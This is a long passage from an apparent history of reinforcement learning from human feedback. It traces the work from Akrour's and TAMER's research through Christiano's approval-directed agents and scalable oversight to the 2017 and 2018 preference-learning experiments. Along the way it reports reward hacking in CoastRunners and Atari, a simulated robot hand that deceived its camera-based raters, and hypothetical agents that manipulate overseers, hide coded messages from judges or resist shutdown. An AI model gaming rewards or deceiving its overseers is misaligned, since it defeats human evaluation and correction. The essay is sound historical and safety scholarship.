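Kaufmann and colleagues credit Akrour's and Cheng's groups with the origin of modern RLHF. The two groups' 2011 papers appeared in the same volume of conference proceedings, which fits the survey's view that they arrived at the idea independently. However, Hüllermeier co-wrote both the Cheng paper and the survey, so the survey gives part of the credit to one of its own authors. The credit to Akrour has better support, because Christiano and colleagues state that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers. They also state that they closely followed Wilson and colleagues in how they collected feedback.

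For work before 2017, Kaufmann and colleagues refer readers to a survey published that year by Christian Wirth and colleagues. They note that Wirth's group, like Christiano and colleagues, counted reward learning as part of preference-based reinforcement learning, while other writers use that name only for methods that train a policy directly from preferences. Under the narrower definition, RLHF differs from the older field in using a reward model. The wider definition includes Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, which used the term "preference-based reinforcement learning" and not "RLHF".

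It is harder to say whether TAMER counts as RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF broadly enough to include numerical ratings, which would make TAMER an early example. But they treat it as a forerunner that learned directly from human rewards, and they limit their survey to methods that do not need a person constantly present.

### Why the work stayed small

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that Akrour's experiments used small discrete problems or systems with four degrees of freedom, and assumed a reward that was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. The point about features is not quite fair to the 2011 and 2012 papers, in which the program built its features from the robot's own readings. It fits the 2014 pole-balancing test, which used nine fixed features, much better.

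Akrour and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that automatic features had a limit too, because the number of situations grows exponentially as the descriptions become finer. The maze robot had eight sensors and two motors. Dividing each of these ten signals into two bands gives 1,024 combinations, and dividing each into four gives about a million. The method could not handle a camera image, which has thousands of signals.

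Akrour and colleagues had to use few features because they wanted the expert to provide only between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings, which is too little information to determine a reward model with many parameters. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons, using clips of a second or two instead of whole behaviours.

Simulated raters saved human time but weakened the evidence. Akrour and colleagues used them to make their results reproducible, and averaged the 2012 results over 101 runs, which would have been tedious for a person. But a simulated expert follows a hand-written rule, such as preferring the car that gets up the hill soonest, and hand-written objectives are what the method was supposed to replace. These experiments therefore show that an algorithm can recover a simple known goal from rankings, but not that people can use rankings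 to teach a goal they can't write down. Christiano and colleagues similarly said it was unclear whether Wilson's method could work with real human feedback.

TAMER did use real people, but its agents learned only from the key presses of someone who was watching. Christiano and colleagues noted that TAMER's tasks were ones an agent could learn fairly quickly, unlike Atari games. In September 2017, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) used neural networks in *Deep TAMER* to extend TAMER to much more complex inputs. Christiano and colleagues had already published their paper by then, so *Deep TAMER* can't show that academic researchers would have got there first, but it does show how soon Stone, a co-author and one of the founders of the academic work, took the same step.

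## Paul Christiano's proposals for training on human approval, 2014–2016

While the academics worked on robots and test problems, Paul Christiano came to human ratings by asking how people could keep control of AI systems that matched or exceeded their own abilities. Christiano, then a computer science PhD student at Berkeley, called this problem AI control and wrote about it on a blog. His first relevant proposal was an agent that acts on a person's approval instead of pursuing a goal.

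Christiano set out the idea in *Approval directed agents*. In a follow-up of 28 November 2015, *Abstract approval-direction*, he wrote that its strengths and weaknesses had become much clearer "over the last year", which dates the original post to about late 2014. He presented the idea as important for AI safety from the start, so it counts as safety-motivated under any reading of the test.

### Approval-directed agents

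In Christiano's example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead choose the action it predicts will best achieve its goal, without considering Hugh's opinion of the action.

Arthur acts differently from a goal-directed agent when he can see something that Hugh can't. Suppose Arthur finds a chess sacrifice that wins in ten moves, but Hugh would see only a lost piece however long he looked. A goal-directed agent would play the sacrifice, but Arthur would not. Christiano accepted that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits the quality of the decisions, because an action has to look good to both.

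Christiano argued that Arthur would be useful mainly because he predicts Hugh's ratings, so Hugh doesn't have to rate anything in practice. One Hugh can therefore oversee many agents. The imagined Hugh can also think for far longer than a real one has time to, with assistants and powerful computers to help him. He can judge small steps, such as which lines of play Arthur should explore, and billions of well-judged small steps might add up to better chess than Hugh plays. Arthur could later help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

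Christiano also gave a small example from his own programming. He had written a function to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, using a simple rule that worked poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choices and ask him when it was unsure.

### Why approval might be safer

Christiano's argument for safety was mostly that an agent trained on approval would fail gracefully when people made mistakes. If designers give a capable agent a slightly wrong goal, the agent has a reason to hide the error, because people who found it would change the goal. But suppose an agent, Arthur, is trained on the approval of an apathetic overseer, Hugh, who rates actions carelessly. Arthur will do careless work, and Hugh will probably notice and can start rating properly.

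A similar argument applies to the off-switch. An agent with strong instructions to shut down may still believe it could serve its users better by running. Arthur shuts down if Hugh would rate shutting down highest. Christiano thus relied on the person's rating, while Russell's group, in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, got a robot to accept the off-switch by making it uncertain about its goal.

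His third argument did the most to make the idea testable. Hugh needs to know only about as much as Arthur does to judge an action, whereas to judge a whole possible future he would need to know what a good world looks like centuries from now. If a diamond is in one of two boxes, Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given Arthur's evidence. Real people can make judgements like that, perhaps with help from AI systems, and a machine can learn from their answers. Christiano wrote that this turned his schemes from speculation into "something we could literally build today".

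### Objections

Christiano listed many of the objections himself. One was that Arthur, the agent, might still have goals, because a system that is very good at predicting Hugh's ratings might plan and pursue goals internally to predict them well. Christiano replied that Arthur's internal decisions could also be approval-directed, with Hugh's ratings governing each step of the reasoning. He still thought this was probably the most important question to follow up, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

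The objection most relevant to RLHF is that an agent seeking high ratings from real people has a reason to manipulate them. It might find an action that distorts the judgement of anyone who looks at that action. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano reported that some safety researchers considered this "a deal-breaker". He also left open whether a real overseer, with a week at most to think, could learn enough to judge a very capable system.

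Even if Hugh is honest and well informed, his ratings can lead Arthur to take bad risks. In Christiano's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggested that ratings should reflect how bad each mistake is. If needless waiting earns 0.995 and driving onto a collapsing bridge earns 0, waiting has an expected rating of 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, so Arthur waits. Akrour and colleagues liked rankings because a designer didn't have to put a number on a patient's death. But in Christiano's example, Arthur stays off the bridge only if the ratings reflect how much worse a collapse is than a needless wait,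 or if Hugh marks down crossings for being risky.

### "Efficient feedback"

Approval-direction was a theory of what an agent should aim at. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano addressed how to make training such an agent feasible, and what he described is close to RLHF.

"Efficient feedback" most likely dates from the second half of 2015, well before the experiments of 2017. The evidence is indirect because the Arbital copy is undated. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalled that his first post on the topic appeared in 2015. The index of his blog, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which he last edited on 2 February 2016, lists "Efficient feedback" close to a post from September 2015.

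The running example is a system that answers questions in ordinary language. The usual way to train it would be to have it imitate answers written by people. Christiano saw several faults in this. The system gets no credit for a good answer that differs from the human one. It can't learn to do better than people on questions it finds easy, or to admit ignorance on questions people could answer. Users will also ask things that rarely come up in conversations between people, such as questions about the system's own peculiar errors.

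People could instead rate the system's own answers. A written answer can train any number of systems, but a rating applies only to one answer from one system, so ratings go out of date as the system improves and its answers change. Christiano's main remedy was to train a second system, the evaluator (now called a reward model), to predict the ratings. The two systems would train in parallel, with the evaluator's predictions training the question-answering system while people kept rating some of its new answers.

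Christiano wasn't sure whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or compare several answers. One advantage he saw in comparisons was that a judgement that answer A is better than answer B stays valid as the system improves. An answer that earned 8 out of 10 early in training might deserve 4 later, so people would have to keep adjusting the old scores. Researchers today usually give a different reason for using comparisons, which is that people find them easier.

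He proposed two more ways to save effort. In active learning, people rate the answers that would improve the evaluator most. In semi-supervised learning, the system also learns from unrated data. The table matches these elements with later developments.

| Element of "Efficient feedback" | Game and robot agents, 2017 | Language models, 2019–2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People judge the system's own output | Yes, short clips | Yes, often after supervised fine-tuning on examples |
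| An evaluator learns to predict the judgements | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator and system train in parallel | Yes | Partly; developers usually train the reward model first |
| Comparisons instead of scores | Yes | Yes |
| Active learning | Yes, with mixed results | Not a standard part |
| Use of unrated data | Yes, the agent's unrated practice | Yes, large amounts of ordinary text before any human feedback |
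| Questions from real users | No | Yes, in InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT |

The match is close, but the post leaves out a good deal. Christiano reported no experiment and gave no algorithm. He did not provide a formula for turning comparisons into rewards, say which learning method would train the system on the evaluator's predictions, or estimate how many ratings it would take. He never mentioned language models, so the later method of adapting a model already trained on huge amounts of text is absent. He also did not discuss overoptimisation, although he had elsewhere raised the related worry about manipulating people.

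Christiano claimed little novelty. He called the evaluator in some sense "a very straightforward approach", though he suspected it would be hard to make it work well. He described active and semi-supervised learning as standard research topics. He did not cite the earlier work of Knox and Stone, Akrour's group or Wilson's group. He may have had the idea independently, but an omission from an informal blog post is weak evidence for that.

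Christiano wanted cheaper feedback for safety reasons. He thought that training with more human involvement was generally better for control, and that its cost was already blocking experiments on AI control. The question-answering system he described, which holds conversations with users, is recognisably a chatbot, but he used it as a research example and his post doesn't discuss a product.

### Rating a sample, and a grant to study it

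People can't rate every decision a busy system makes. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposed that they rate a random sample, drawn after the system has made the decisions. If the system can't predict which decisions will be in the sample, its behaviour in training can't differ noticeably from its behaviour in use.

For example, suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and people rate 1,000 of them. A fault that affects 1% of decisions should turn up about ten times in the sample. But a single disastrous decision has a 99% chance of not being in the sample, and even if it is, the rating may come too late. Christiano recalled in 2023 that he already had a version of this worry in 2015, when he thought an AI system that turned on its overseers could do harm too quickly for them to correct it.

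Christiano's project "Counterfactual Human Oversight" received a Future of Life Institute grant, with a recommended amount of $50,000, through a programme funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*). In the project summary, Christiano proposed basing a system's behaviour on what a human operator would have done if involved, and warned that autonomous systems could be dangerous if they pursued "an incorrect or incomplete goal". The grant also supported his blog.

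Davey (2016), in *Supervising AI Growth*, explained the project using the example of a phone that interrupts a call to announce a calendar event. The phone has never done this before and can't tell whether it was right to, so it sends a record of the decision to an evaluator, who asks the owner. Davey wrote that when the phone understands the world better than the evaluator does, people should use a less capable AI system to help them judge a more capable one, and then use that one to help judge the next.

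Earlier in 2016, Christiano had worked this sequence into a fuller proposal called ALBA. A person first trains a weak system by rating its behaviour. The person then works with many copies of that system to rate a stronger one, because together they can judge harder questions than the person could alone. The cycle then repeats. Every round depends on learning from ratings that take a lot of work to produce, so Christiano saw what became RLHF as one component of a larger proposal.

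### Scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Christiano's ideas reached a wider machine learning audience in June 2016 through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which he co-wrote with five others. *Concrete Problems* set out five practical research problems. One was scalable oversight, which means getting good behaviour from a system when checking it properly takes too many resources to do often.

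"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its user might really want an office they would be happy with after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training run, so the robot has to learn mostly from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible. These signals miss things, such as dirt under the rug. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone, and it can't keep asking everyone in the office whether they have lost something.

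Amodei and colleagues proposed studying semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of its attempts but has to do well in all of them. They acknowledged that their discussion drew heavily on an informal essay that Christiano, one of the co-authors, had published on his blog. Suppose that a robot cleans an office 1,000 times and people inspect it thoroughly 100 times. An ordinary method could throw away the other 900 attempts and learn slowly from the 100. A better method trains a model on the 100 inspections to predict the reward and uses its estimates for the remaining 900, giving them less weight where the model is unsure. The robot might learn that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection, and later that the look of the floor usually predicts the person's answer.

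"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is more cautious about advanced AI than Christiano's blog. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing extreme scenarios with superintelligent machines could become needlessly speculative, and they wrote about accidents in ordinary machine learning instead. They still expected these problems to matter more as AI became more capable, so the paper counts as safety-motivated work, though less clearly than Christiano's posts.

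Their suggested experiments were close to a plan for the work of 2017. They would start with balancing a pole on a cart, showing the agent its reward in a random 10% of attempts, and move on to Atari games. Later tasks, such as robot locomotion, would have much more complex rewards, which a person could supply directly if the agent learned from few enough of them. Although they proposed this research for safety, they also noted in 2016 that success would probably be useful for reinforcement learning "independent of its relevance to safety".

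### Disagreement among safety researchers

Some safety researchers thought the effort should go elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) devoted much of its 2014 research agenda to what it called highly reliable agent design, a general theory of how to build a reasoning system that dependably pursues a given set of objectives. MIRI reasoned that nobody can prove that a machine pursues our goals without first knowing what it means to pursue a goal rationally. Christiano responded in *Abstract approval-direction*. He argued that if an approval-directed agent starts with a flawed theory of decisions, its overseer will reject the actions that reveal the flaw, so the designers needn't settle the theory in advance. He called it a "long shot" that a clearer theory of rational agency would by itself yield effective algorithms that are easy to analyse.

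By 2016 the two sides were closer than this exchange suggests. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out MIRI's second agenda in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It covered eight topics in machine learning, and they credited Christiano with strongly influencing two of them. They also recognised that TAMER, Knox and Stone's method of training agents with key presses, was an early version of an approval-directed agent. Christiano had not made this connection in "Efficient feedback".

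Taylor and colleagues doubted whether the overseer could tell good work from bad. A system that writes novels, for example, might be much less intelligent than its human judge and still get away with plagiarism, because copying a book and rewording it is easier than detecting the copy. In a second example, a system that draws pictures of cats hides coded messages in the fine detail of the images. Without the key, even a highly intelligent judge could not distinguish a message from random noise. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees as strong as the system making no significant mistakes after a certain period, and human ratings alone could not provide them. As a possible way forward, they took up Christiano's suggestion that the system produce a report alongside each piece of work to help the judge assess it.

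In 2023 Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical and so took no interest in its deeper problems. If he is right, this strengthens his claim to have foreseen the method, because he pursued it when others had dismissed it.

Documents from the time support only part of this. Cost was clearly a concern, since Christiano called it a serious obstacle in "Efficient feedback", and Amodei and colleagues built a research problem around it. But Amodei and colleagues, who included researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI, also wrote that learning to predict the reward "may be eminently feasible", partly because existing methods already contained something similar. They cited a study that had done it with direct human feedback. Taylor and colleagues set cost aside and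 worried about deception even when feedback was cheap. Christiano had once doubted that training with people could help to define correct behaviour for sophisticated AI, and he remarked that practising AI researchers mostly didn't share that doubt. However, researchers could believe that such training would help in principle and still find it too expensive.

None of these documents records anyone dismissing the method because of its cost. Christiano was describing conversations, which seldom leave a record, and his account may well be accurate. But most of the evidence that he was going against prevailing opinion about cost comes from him, and he gave it after ChatGPT had made the subject contentious.

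## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, 2017

By the end of 2016 Christiano had described how to train an AI system on people's judgements but had not built one. That December, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI published a good example of the problem he wanted to solve. Their *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. Among other remedies, Clark and Amodei suggested having people evaluate the agent's attempts. They thought a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling.

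Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017 and took this up as a project. He recalled in 2023 that he had considered using simulated raters, but that Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that real people would be more persuasive.

Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown, all then at OpenAI, wrote the paper with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Brown had moved to Google Brain by the time of the conference version. OpenAI and DeepMind both presented the project as the work of their safety teams, and OpenAI used its announcement to recruit for its team.

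### Three processes at once

The algorithm maintains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in a game or simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more reward from the reward model.
2. The program picks pairs of short clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

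These processes run at the same time, so the reward function keeps changing while the policy is learning from it. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose reinforcement learning methods that can cope with such changes. For the robots they used trust region policy optimisation, which Schulman, Abbeel and three others had published in 2015.

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The program records a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards the "can't tell" answers.

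The person judges a whole clip, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step. Christiano and colleagues therefore added up the predicted rewards over each clip and put the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula to predict which clip the person would prefer. An Atari clip has 25 steps. Suppose the agent wins a point in Pong at one step of clip A, and the reward model assigns 2 to that step, 0 to the other steps of clip A, and 0.04 to every step of clip B. The totals are 2 and 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer A. The person doesn't mark which step mattered, so the reward model has to learn this from many clips, some with a winning shot and some without.

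Under this formula, a rater who presses the wrong key can greatly increase the loss. If the two clips' totals are 10 and 0, the formula gives the worse clip a probability of about 0.00005, so choosing it by mistake adds about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. Half of those random answers would pick the worse clip, so its probability can't fall below 5%, and a mistake adds at most about 3.

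The researchers also trained an ensemble of reward models, usually three. Each learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, in which some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. The policy's reward was the average of the models' rescaled outputs. The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show a person. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, used each model to predict the person's choice, and showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

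For example, suppose the three models put the chance that a person prefers the left clip at 90%, 50% and 10% for one pair, and at 50% each for another. Both pairs average 50%. All three models rate the clips in the second pair as about equally good, but their predictions for the first pair conflict, so a person's answer there will correct at least one of them. Akrour's group had chosen questions by estimating how useful each answer would be. Christiano and colleagues thought that was the better principle and called their own rule "a crude approximation".

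### Tasks with a known score

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. The researchers hid it from the agent during training and used it afterwards to measure the agent's performance. To avoid giving the agent clues about the reward, they also blacked out the on-screen score in the Atari games and stopped ending a simulated robot's attempt when it fell over, since that would suggest that falling was bad.

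"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" compared human feedback with two alternatives. One was feedback from a simulated rater, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The other was ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward at every step.

The eight simulated robotics tasks included making a one-legged robot called Hopper and a four-legged one called Ant move to the right. People made 700 comparisons for each task, at three to five seconds each, which took less than an hour. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from the simulated rater, it did slightly better than with the true reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. People did clearly better than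 the simulated rater on Ant, apparently because they had been instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

On six of the eight robotics tasks, the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and followed written instructions on what to reward rather than their own tastes. For Hopper, the instructions were to reward movement to the right and use height as the tiebreaker. On the other two tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short. The contractors' results show that ordinary people can convey a goal through comparisons when someone has already put it into words.

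The Atari experiments covered seven games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. Contractors first had to play the game for five minutes. These games were harder for the method. With the simulated rater, it matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons, and approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. It never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout, though it improved a good deal on both. Human feedback usually did about as well as the same number of simulated comparisons or slightly worse, and often about as well as simulated feedback that used 40% fewer comparisons.

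Enduro and Qbert departed from this pattern. In Enduro, a driving game, the player has to overtake other cars. An agent acting at random almost never does, so it has little to learn from. The human raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the agent they trained beat the one that used the same learning algorithm with the true score. In Qbert, a character changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them. The agent trained by people never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge.

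Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter about the failures in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, than the paper was. They wrote that in a couple of games, "like Qbert and Breakout", the system "failed to work at all". They also called the Enduro result superhuman, while the paper says only that it was comparable to what DQN, another standard algorithm, had achieved by learning from the game's score.

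Christiano and colleagues ran each human-feedback experiment only once, while they averaged the other curves over five runs on the robotics tasks and three on Atari. It is therefore unclear whether people would again beat the simulated rater on Ant or fail on Qbert. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. The broad finding is more reliable than any single comparison because it held across most of fifteen tasks.

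### Backflips and a deceptive hand

The method was meant to teach goals that have no reward function, so the researchers also tested it on three such goals. They taught Hopper to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. They taught Cheetah, a two-legged robot, to run on one leg with 800 comparisons. They used about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them. It did so for much of the time, though changes in the background confused it.

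OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice. The person giving feedback watched about 45 minutes of it, assuming each clip lasted one and a half seconds.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how anyone would write a reward function for such behaviours. But OpenAI's announcement, which Amodei and Christiano wrote with their colleague Alex Ray, has a footnote giving a reward function for the backflip, the best-known demonstration of the method. They spent two hours on this short formula, which multiplies the robot's backward rotation by a bonus for height and a few other terms. The robot learned to backflip, but they judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the one trained by human feedback, which had also taken less time. The researchers gave the feedback for all three new behaviours themselves and published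 videos instead of scores, since there was no true reward to score against.

OpenAI's announcement also reported a failure that isn't in the paper. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts through a camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

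More feedback, the usual remedy for a faulty reward model, would not have helped here. The reward model had correctly learned what the raters approved of, but the raters were wrong, and more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the same trick. Safety researchers had raised this worry about using approval as a training signal before the experiment, and the problem returned in a more serious form with language models. In 2017 it was easy to fix because the researchers could recognize that this was not a real grasp.

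### What happened when feedback stopped early

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the algorithm mattered by removing them one at a time, with the simulated rater making the comparisons. The most informative test collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so its rallies repeated the same sequence of events endlessly.

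A reward model trained only on early clips can fail because those clips come from an untrained policy. A beginner at Pong misses the ball constantly and hardly ever wins a point, so the reward model will probably learn much about missing and little about winning. Reinforcement learning then produces a player that never misses. Its long rallies are unlike anything in the comparisons, so the reward model can rate them far too highly. Leike and colleagues gave this explanation in more general terms and classed the result as reward hacking. When people keep comparing clips during training, they see the long rallies and can mark them down.

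Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to be "intertwined" with reinforcement learning. This was a practical argument for an approach Christiano had proposed in 2015 for a different reason, that ratings go out of date as the system changes.

The other tests gave more mixed results:

- **Choosing questions by disagreement.** On some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random.
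- **Clips or single frames.** On the robotics tasks, people would have needed to compare many more single frames to get the same result. A rater takes a while just to understand what a very short clip shows, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which that time no longer dominated.
- **Comparisons or scores.** When the simulated rater gave the true total reward for each clip instead of a preference, the robots learned much worse, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

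The comparison with scores partly supports the choice Christiano had been unsure about in "Efficient feedback". But a program gave the scores, and they were exact, so the comparison can't test whether people are more consistent when they compare than when they score.

### Twenty-five dollars of computing, thirty-six of labour

The paper's strongest evidence that human feedback was practical is a footnote on cost. Training an Atari agent took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took roughly five hours of human work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns, since the computing already cost about as much as the human labor.

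In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences," people judged very little of the agent's experience. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, and 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips covered 275,000 of them, or about 0.5%.

The $36 labour figure is probably too low. Five thousand comparisons in five hours means one every 3.6 seconds without a break. The follow-up study in 2018 assumed 750 comparisons an hour, which would put the labour at about $48. Neither figure includes the cost of writing instructions, managing contractors or repeating failed runs. But even several times $36 would be trivial for a research laboratory, so the conclusion still holds for tasks like these, where a person can judge a clip at a glance, though judging a long written answer takes longer. Leike and colleagues also gave a less favourable assessment than the paper's, writing that the number of clip pairs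 needed, several hundred to several thousand, would have to come down before the method suited real problems.

### What the researchers claimed, and why they did it

Christiano and colleagues claimed to have taught by far the most complex behaviours yet learned from human feedback, and to have provided "the first evidence" that such methods could scale up economically to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning. They did not claim the basic idea as their own, and listed ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings. They described their setting as a special case of Hadfield-Menell's cooperative game in which the human can only state preferences. The likeness is limited, because the ensemble's disagreement affects only which clips a person sees, not how cautiously the agent acts.

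Reviewers for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper by Christiano and colleagues, disagreed about how much the scaling was worth. One thought the paper would "get a lot of attention from the community". Another considered it a trivial extension of earlier preference methods that had met no major difficulties. A third hesitated to accept it because the contribution was "rather incremental". Christiano recalls that people had dismissed training on expensive human judgements as impractical, yet two of the three reviewers complained that it was too obvious. They had already read the results, which may have made the method's success seem inevitable. Still, their complaints show that these specialists saw the 2017 algorithm as the next step in a familiar line of work, with neural networks added.

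The third reviewer also doubted that an agent trained on a simulated rater's answers could beat one trained on the rewards themselves, since those answers show only which of two clips has the higher reward. Christiano and colleagues argued that the reward model makes learning easier by giving credit for behaviour that usually leads to a reward. In the conference version, they allowed that the difference might also come from the scale of the rewards or a setting of the learning algorithm.

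The researchers' motives are clearer. The paper cited Bostrom and Russell on misalignment and ended with the hope that powerful systems could serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". OpenAI began its announcement by describing the removal of hand-written goals as one step towards safe AI, and said it would continue to work with DeepMind on "long-term AI safety". The press also saw the work as safety research, as in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). The work easily meets the test for safety-motivated research, and all of this evidence dates from June 2017, before anyone had a chatbot to defend.

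*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* also gives a reason besides safety for the work. Before mentioning misalignment, its introduction argues that dealing with goals that are hard to specify would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". OpenAI later released a version of the code, so anyone could try the method for their own purposes. In *Gathering human feedback*, OpenAI described the technique as a step towards safe AI that "also applies to reinforcement learning problems with rewards that are hard to specify". The code was fewer than 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents, and came with a web page for collecting the comparisons. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, one programmer described reproducing the paper to get better at machine learning, and called the original work one of the coolest things of the previous year.

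### The 2018 follow-up

The next year, four researchers at DeepMind and two at OpenAI continued the work in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike et al., 2018), which tried to fix two weaknesses. Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, so a person supplies only a few hundred bits an hour. Also, an agent that starts from random behaviour may never do anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to go a long way before scoring, learning from comparisons alone made no progress.

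Ibarz and colleagues therefore started with demonstrations. The agent first learned to imitate a few games played by an expert game tester, then improved on them using a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons. This method beat imitation alone on seven of nine Atari games. The demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

"Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences" also reported "superhuman" play on Pong and Enduro. The human baseline was the game tester, who lost at Pong by eight points on average and won none of the recorded games. It still matters that the agents beat him, because an agent that only imitates can't be expected to beat its teacher.

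The appendix of "Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) compares that paper's scores without demonstrations to the 2017 scores. The main difference between the methods is the reinforcement learning algorithm, which was DQN in 2018 and A3C in 2017.

| Game | 2018, DQN, 6,800 comparisons | 2017, A3C, 5,500 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
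| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The same kind of feedback gave very different results depending on the algorithm that learned from it, so a poor score on one game doesn't show that people's preferences were the problem.

Ibarz and colleagues tried two of the methods that Christiano had proposed in "Efficient feedback" for reducing the human feedback needed, and neither worked well. Choosing the questions on which the ensemble disagreed most did no better than choosing at random and slowed training, so they dropped the ensemble. Semi-supervised learning brought little improvement and made training less stable. They kept Christiano's central proposal, a learned model that stands in for the human judge and that people keep correcting.

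Their most important experiment froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents from scratch against them. This didn't help significantly in any game, even though the agents no longer had to wait for the reward model to improve, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agents did much worse. The reward model's score kept rising while the real game score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the model that the original agents had never reached or that new comparisons had closed.

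This was overoptimisation, measured in a learned reward model four years before ChatGPT. Ibarz and colleagues found that it persisted only when the feedback had stopped, and concluded that keeping a person in the loop was "effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games". But in most of their experiments, a program that knew the true score and couldn't be fooled gave the feedback instead of a person. The robot hand example had already shown that a rater who can be fooled may keep rewarding the trick.

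In some runs, human contractors compared the clips instead of a program. They matched the program on most games and beat it on Beamrider, but did clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the comparisons, which had little effect except in Montezuma's Revenge. Their attempts to help the agent caused more trouble, producing the same kind of fault as a badly written reward function. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked the agent down for dying, which the game doesn't punish, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

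Other researchers later criticized both weaknesses. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) objected that the 2017 method needed thousands of labels and constant human supervision while the policy was learning. "Constant" slightly overstates it, since the contractors in the 2018 study labelled new clips about every six hours, but someone did have to be available throughout. McKinney, Duan and colleagues returned to the frozen-model problem in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They pointed out that researchers mostly judged a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it, which could miss rewards that fail to train a new policy from scratch and so never captured what people wanted.

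## Human feedback on language models and summaries, 2017–2020

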